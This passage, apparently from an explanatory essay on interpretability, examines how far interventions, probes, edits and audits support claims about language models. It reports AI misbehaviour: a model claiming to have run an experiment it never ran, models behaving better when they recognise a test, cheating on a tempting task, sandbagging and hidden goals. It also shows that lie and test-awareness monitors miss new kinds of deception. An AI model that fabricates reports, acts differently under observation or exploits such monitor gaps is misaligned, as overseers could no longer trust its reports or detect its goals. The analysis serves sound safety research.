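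Setting the first unit to 0 gives an unnatural state, but this is harmless because nothing downstream uses that unit. The same researchers call a divergence "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway that the network never uses on natural inputs. Suppose the two-feature network had another unit that stayed at zero until the second number exceeded 1.5, then reversed the output. No natural input would activate this unit, but the state (0, 2) would, and a researcher might mistake its effect for part of the normal mechanism.

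Their remedy adds a penalty during training that keeps the altered activity close to natural activity along the directions that affect the output. The penalty reduces both kinds of divergence, but they tested it only in a few simple settings and had no general way to tell the two kinds apart. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) gives one reason this is hard. In a real network, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason, so there are no correct labels for checking a detector.

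A natural-looking state doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion either. With base (−3, −1) and source (3, −1), the map that reads the first unit and writes along (1, 1/3) produces (3, 1). This is one of the network's four natural states, so no measure of divergence would detect a problem. But the output is +1, although both original inputs give −1. Parasites in language models can also change the output through natural-looking states, because their steering directions may be active on ordinary inputs.

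### Causes that an intervention leaves hidden

Even a sound intervention may reveal only part of a mechanism. A strong intervention, for example, can hide the effects of other causes. After the diagonal swap, the second number is 3*a*ₛ plus a term of at most 1 that depends on *b*, so the output follows *a* in all eight pairs. *b* appears to have no influence, even though it is the only feature the network normally uses.

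Backup mechanisms can hide causes too. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example of what philosophers call *preemption*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have broken it. Language models have similar backups, such as attention heads that become important only after the usual heads are disabled. A researcher who disables components one at a time may find the usual cause if the backup compensates only partly. To find the backup, the researcher has to disable the usual cause first.

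If both rocks arrive together, removing either one changes nothing, so testing one cause at a time misses both. Mueller calls this *overdetermination*. It may be less common in language models than their redundancy suggests, because components with similar effects often add to one another, so each has its own measurable effect. As of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

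Testing components one at a time can also miss those that work only as a group. Wu and colleagues looked for name position in individual attention heads of layer 8 in GPT-2, including two that earlier work had identified as important. Intervening on any single head flipped no answers. Intervening on those two together flipped fewer than 20%, and the researchers needed nearly all the heads to recover the full effect.

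Causes further back in a chain are easy to miss because an effect can depend on its immediate cause without depending on earlier ones. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker and makes the hiker duck, which saves the hiker's life. But the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved, so the boulder didn't save the hiker. Similarly, an early component in a network may affect a middle one, and the middle one the output, without the early one noticeably affecting the output.

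Mueller found such missing steps in Pythia-70M. An earlier study had mapped how the model continues a numbered list and found a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence. The map showed nothing leading into this feature because it included only components that affected the final answer. Mueller measured effects on the feature itself and found that detectors for particular numbers fed into detectors for lists of numbers, which fed into detectors for increasing sequences. The first map had correctly identified the feature as a cause of the answer but didn't explain how the model computed the feature.

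An intervention that confirms one cause shows at most that this component can affect the output under the conditions tested. To claim a complete mechanism, a researcher would in principle have to test every combination of components, which is impossible in a large model. Mueller recommends searching for combinations step by step, using more varied inputs, and activating normally inactive components as well as disabling active ones. Activating inactive components helps to find backup components, but it also increases the risk of triggering a dormant pathway and mistaking it for one the model normally uses.

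### Tests that help

Changing the task or breaking a correlation in the data is more useful than only testing new examples of the same kind. If *a* and *b* have always agreed, for instance, the researcher needs inputs where they differ. The MLP direction in GPT-2 kept its effect on new names and templates, and the sentiment parasite worked with new vocabulary. These tests rule out memorisation, but a spurious link between two directions can also generalise to new examples.

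Several other tests expose the diagonal swap, but each can also go wrong:

| Test | Result for the diagonal swap | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole state between inputs that differ only in *a* | The output stays the same | Two real signals that cancel would give the same result |
| Swap each unit separately between those inputs | Neither swap has an effect | In a large model, the researcher must first find the right way to split the direction |
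| Compare the altered state with natural ones | (0, 2) never occurs | Other misleading swaps produce natural states |
| Train the same kind of map to find a false rule | It finds "output *a*" | Success shows that the method is too permissive, not that every result is false |

Deleting the learned direction is a poor test here. It removes the diagonal component of the state (3*a*, *b*), leaving ((3*a* − *b*)/2, (*b* − 3*a*)/2). The output becomes −*a* and accuracy falls to 50%, so a researcher might conclude that the network needs the direction and therefore uses *a*. Deletion was more informative in Llama because the model could add almost perfectly without the parasite's two dimensions.

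The best positive evidence comes from tracing which parts of the network write to a direction and which parts read from it. Makelov and colleagues did this for the residual direction in GPT-2. The heads in layers 7 and 8 that pass on the position of the repeated name wrote to this direction. It also closely matched the direction the later heads' attention was most sensitive to, with a cosine of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because every update at a given position passes through it, so an earlier component can't bypass the patch at that position. Tracing is slow, and in GPT-2 it relied on an existing map of the mechanism. Researchers don't have such a map for most of what language models do.

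## Which assumptions monitoring, explanation, editing and auditing need

Many practical uses of a model's activity don't require a traced mechanism, but evidence that is good enough for one use can be useless for another. For example, a probe that reads *a* from the first unit of the two-feature network is an ideal alarm for detecting when *a* is +1, but it doesn't explain any of the network's answers. It also can't support a claim that the network holds nothing besides *a*, because it would work equally well whether or not the second unit held *b*.

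### Monitoring

A monitor flags some of a deployed model's inputs or replies. The signal it reads must accompany what the monitor is meant to detect in deployment, but the model need not use that signal. For example, a company can catch requests for help with hacking by monitoring activity that has no effect on the model's replies, as long as such requests keep producing that activity.

Google already uses probes to monitor its language model, Gemini, for misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect misuse for cyberattacks. Existing designs performed poorly when inputs changed from short to long. New designs handled long inputs, but they also needed varied training data to generalise broadly. These findings informed the probes Google now uses.

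Lies are harder to monitor because a model can lie in many ways. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged about 450 statements true or false, sometimes under a system prompt (the operator's instructions) that told it to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it judged correctly without that instruction. Detectors with full access received the question, the reply, a summary of the reply's word probabilities and the model's hidden states, but not the system prompt.

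The researchers then applied the trained detectors to other kinds of lie, in which the model denied knowing an answer when the user stated a harmful purpose, chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, or contradicted its established description of itself. The average AUROC was 0.99 on new statements with the original kind of lie, but 0.67 on the other kinds. When the model changed its answer, the scores were 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, which is no better than guessing.

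More training data often made this worse. Detectors that used hidden states kept improving on the original kind of lie, but their scores on other kinds held steady up to about 560 training transcripts and then fell slightly. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors had partly learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive. The results for Llama fit this explanation, since the detectors' performance dropped least on Llama's lies about itself, where the system prompt can also tell it to lie.

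A successful transfer test can be misleading if it leaves unchanged something the probe may rely on. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on honest and false answers to 12 geography questions. The probe perfectly separated honest from false answers about science and history, but the training and test prompts shared a template, so the probe may have learned the template. Testing it on lies elicited in a different way would have been more informative.

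Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a partial remedy. A probe limited to a few well-chosen principal components of the training activity did almost as well on new datasets as probes trained on those datasets. But the components are hard to choose. Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to judge, from examples, whether each component captured deception in a form that would transfer. This closed 78% of the gap on a dataset about insider trading but only 25% on one about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

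Probes for test awareness have similar problems. Developers want to know whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use, because it might behave better when it recognises a test. Earlier studies trained probes to separate benchmark questions from users' messages, but these also differ in format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied format separately by using a language model to rewrite users' messages as benchmark-style questions. Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark served as tests in free form. The table shows how often probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified each group as a test:

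| Training data | Benchmark questions | Lines from dialogue benchmark | Users' messages | Users' messages in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and users' messages | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The probe with the usual training data responded to a prompt's format rather than to whether it was a test. A second probe, trained on all four groups, avoided most of these errors, but the held-out examples came from the same four sources, so it may have learned to recognise those sources. Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, and both classified 0% of them as tests.

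A monitor's usefulness also depends on how rare its target is, which AUROC does not reflect. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, 100,000 replies contain 100 lies. The monitor catches 95 of them and flags 999 honest replies, so fewer than one alarm in eleven is correct. The monitor may still be valuable as a first filter. Kramár and colleagues got the best accuracy with little compute by pairing probes with language models prompted to act as classifiers.

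Evidence that the model uses a signal can help with monitoring, because it gives a reason to expect the signal to stay correlated with the behavior being monitored. If a model has to enter a certain state to tell a certain kind of lie, that state will accompany every lie of that kind. But the model may have other ways to lie, so the monitor still needs testing on varied and realistic cases.

### Explanation

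Saying that a model gave an answer because of an internal feature is a causal claim, so even a very stable correlation isn't enough to support it. AI companies make such claims in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models.

One example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The blogger cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that a judge model scored transcripts of automated behavioural tests from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that readouts of the tested model's activity connected this awareness to a concrete choice. In Anthropic's words, the model "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice". Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

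Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes such readouts, in which a *natural language autoencoder* turns the activity at one token into an English description. Another Claude model then reads the transcript alongside these descriptions and looks for places where the descriptions differ from or go beyond what the model wrote.

In one session without tools for running code, Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for a game's computer opponent and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The readouts at those words included "never actually ran it in the session" and "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". Anthropic listed this as a case where the model makes something up and internally knows that it did.

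To get from such readouts to a statement that awareness shaped a choice, a researcher needs several premises:

- The description reflects information that the model itself had worked out. A capable decoder might instead infer for itself that no code had run, much as the quadratic probe computed *ab*.
- The state stands for the judgement in question, such as "this is false", and not only for related facts, such as the absence of any program output.
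- The model used that state when it chose its words.
- The transcripts resemble the cases to which the researcher applies the conclusion.

Anthropic's statement about fabrication needs only the first two premises, because it concerns what the model knew. The same is true of its June 2026 statement that Mythos 5 is aware that some of its actions are transgressive while it engages in them. The 43% figure also needs the third premise. In its analysis of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported no intervention on the states it described, so the readouts are not evidence that the model used those states. The readouts came mostly from an early version of the model and from transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged, so they can show that a pattern occurs, but not how common it is.

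According to cheema, the card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect that test awareness has on the model's behaviour. One way to estimate this is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this by adding one line to a task designed to tempt models to cheat, stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, the general-release version of the same model, fell from 34% to 7% of runs. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. These tentative results from one task show that announcing a test can change behaviour, but the 43% figure is about awareness that a model may develop without being told.

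Changing the internal state is a more direct test. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with test awareness in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8%. When researchers steered another model in a similar way, it mentioned tests less often but misbehaved about as often as before. A readout of test awareness could look the same in both models. The increase in Claude Sonnet 4.5 still needs to be compared with the effect of subtracting other directions of equal size.

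Gradient attribution estimates how much a small change in a feature would change the output, and it takes less compute than intervening. The online summary *White-Box Interpretability* reports that Anthropic used it to identify causally important features in Claude Mythos Preview. The estimate may be wrong for large changes, so researchers still need to confirm important cases by intervening.

### Editing

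Editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer. This doesn't require knowing how the model produced the old answer, but researchers expected that knowledge to help. If they could find where a model stores a fact, they would know which weights to change.

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a method of locating facts called *causal tracing*. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works as follows:

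1. Run the model normally and save its hidden states.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less probable.
3. Restore one saved state at a time and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" reports large effects in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, especially in the MLPs. Its editing method, ROME, therefore changes the weights of an MLP in one of those layers.

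In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing shows which layers to edit. They measured the tracing effect for many facts at different layers, then edited the same facts at those layers. Tracing gave essentially no information about which layer would be best to edit, and edits could succeed in layers where the tracing effect was weak. They also tested variants of the task, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing helped predict success in one variant, but the layer number was a much better predictor.

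The two-feature network shows how this can happen. Suppose someone wants to change a single answer, so that the network outputs +1 when *a* is +1 and *b* is −1, and keeps its other three answers. Interventions correctly locate the source of the answer in the second unit. But changing only that unit's output weight and adding a constant can't produce the desired edit, because (3, −1) and (−3, −1) have the same second number. The edit becomes possible if the unused first unit gets an output weight of 1/3 and the output step adds a constant of 0.5:

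| Hidden state | Old output | New sum | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | +1 | 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 | +1 |
| (3, −1) | −1 | 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 | +1 |
| (−3, 1) | +1 | −1 + 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 | +1 |
| (−3, −1) | −1 | −1 − 1 + 0.5 = −1.5 | −1 |

So the editor needs *a* to single out one input, even though we can learn nothing from it about how the network normally answers. Makelov and colleagues gave a related explanation for language models, connecting patches along the misleading directions discussed in the previous section to the kind of weight change that ROME makes. An edit may therefore work by creating a new route to the output, without altering the place where the model originally stored the fact.

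Conversely, a successful edit is little evidence that the edited location originally produced the behaviour. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch optimised edits at different locations in a language model and found that edits at random locations could be as effective as training the whole model for the desired behaviour.

Localisation can still be useful if it identifies part of a mechanism. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Phillip Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared edits to components chosen mainly for their effect on the output with edits to components that appeared to look up facts. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the question or answer format changed, were harder to undo by further training, and had fewer side effects. This doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who tested a different way of locating facts.

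An editor also has to check what follows from the new fact. If an edit makes the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the model should also say that it is in Italy. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested such consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) and found that editing methods often failed to change related answers consistently.

### Auditing

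An audit may conclude that a model lacks something, such as a hidden goal or dangerous knowledge. A search that finds nothing supports this conclusion only if it would probably have found the thing. Let *p* be the probability of a hidden goal before the audit, and let *s* be the chance that the audit would detect the goal if it existed. If the audit never gives false alarms, the probability that the goal exists despite a clean result is

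*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

Suppose the probability *p* that a model has the goal is 10% before the audit, and let *s* be the probability that the audit detects the goal if it is present. A clean result lowers the 10% to 5.3% if *s* is 50%, to 1.1% if *s* is 90%, and to 0.11% if *s* is 99%. To give strong assurance, the audit therefore has to cover nearly every form the goal could take and nearly every situation that could activate it.

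Researchers can estimate *s* for goals that they plant themselves. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier auditing game in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. But goals that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones. The lie detectors in the same paper had a similar problem, since they scored almost perfectly on one kind of lie but missed others. An auditor who claims that a model never lies must cover even the kinds of lie that nobody has thought of yet, whereas the operator of a monitor can retrain it after discovering a new kind.

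The absence of a piece of information from a model's answers is weak evidence that the model lacks it. When Fedzechkina and colleagues asked models about an object in an image, the scores for "Yes" and "No" mainly revealed factors that affected the answer, such as noise in the image. Probes given more of the models' final scores could also recover the object's size and material and, to some extent, the properties of other objects.

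Searching inside the model is better but incomplete, because probes test only for labelled features and sparse autoencoders can miss rare ones. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding as one risk of using interpretability for safety.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how a company argues for absence. One of its main claims is that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely to be pervasive in its models. The report bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of the actual training, and tests of the current models. Two of these arguments support only the conclusion that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", so the overall claim depends on combining the arguments. Combining them would add less support if they shared a weakness, such as models that recognise tests and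 behave differently in them. The report lists this among its limitations.

Pervasive misalignment should appear in many situations, so even a limited sample might reveal it, but detecting misalignment that appears only in rare contexts would require much wider coverage. When this rare misalignment is severe, the report instead claims that the expected harm is low.

### Why a list of features is not a full description

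The most ambitious kind of audit would list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. This relies on the *strong feature hypothesis*, which holds that the whole computation consists of features that people can understand, each with its own direction, so a long enough list would describe the model completely. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that many features have directions, but that doesn't show that such a list would cover everything a model does.

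An auditor can have a complete list of a network's features and still not know which function the network computes. The two-feature network and the network that outputs *a* have the same hidden state and therefore the same list, but they compute different functions.

It is also unclear when a catalogue is complete. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A catalogue with six entries captures this structure, but a larger one might list the nine combinations, such as "red circle" and "blue square". A catalogue with one entry for every input could reconstruct the activity perfectly without explaining anything. Adding entries therefore doesn't necessarily bring an auditor closer to a full description.

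Some entries may have no clear meaning on their own. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times may keep a counter that matters to the computation but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. An auditor who labels features by the inputs that activate them most could easily overlook or misunderstand such a counter.

A system can also pursue a goal without representing it. *Styles of Mental Representation* (Dennett, 1983) discusses this kind of *tacit* representation. A bacterium behaves in ways that help it reproduce, but presumably does not represent reproduction as a goal. A chess program may prefer one move because it searched thousands of continuations. It stores the resulting scores, but perhaps no single state contains the reason for its choice.

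A defender could reply that an audit needs to find only the dangerous features, and that complex plans probably require explicit internal states. This more modest assumption may be true, but it still needs evidence, for example from models trained in many different ways to pursue hidden goals. A catalogue of features is much more useful for showing that something is present than that it is absent, since a single feature with a confirmed harmful role is informative even if many others are missing.

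The four purposes compare as follows:

| Purpose | Assumption needed | Evidence that would support it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The signal accompanies the target in deployment | Tests on new kinds of cases, formats and input lengths, with realistic rates of the target | The probe detects a cue that accompanied the target only in training |
| Explanation | The model used the feature to produce the answer | Interventions that change the answer as predicted, compared with suitable controls | The researcher treats a readout as a cause |
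| Editing | The change has the intended effect and little else | Tests of rephrased questions, consequences and unrelated answers | The target answer changes, but related answers do not |
| Auditing | The search would find the goal or knowledge in almost any form | High detection rates for many kinds of planted goals or knowledge, in varied situations | The auditor treats a narrow search that found nothing as proof of absence |
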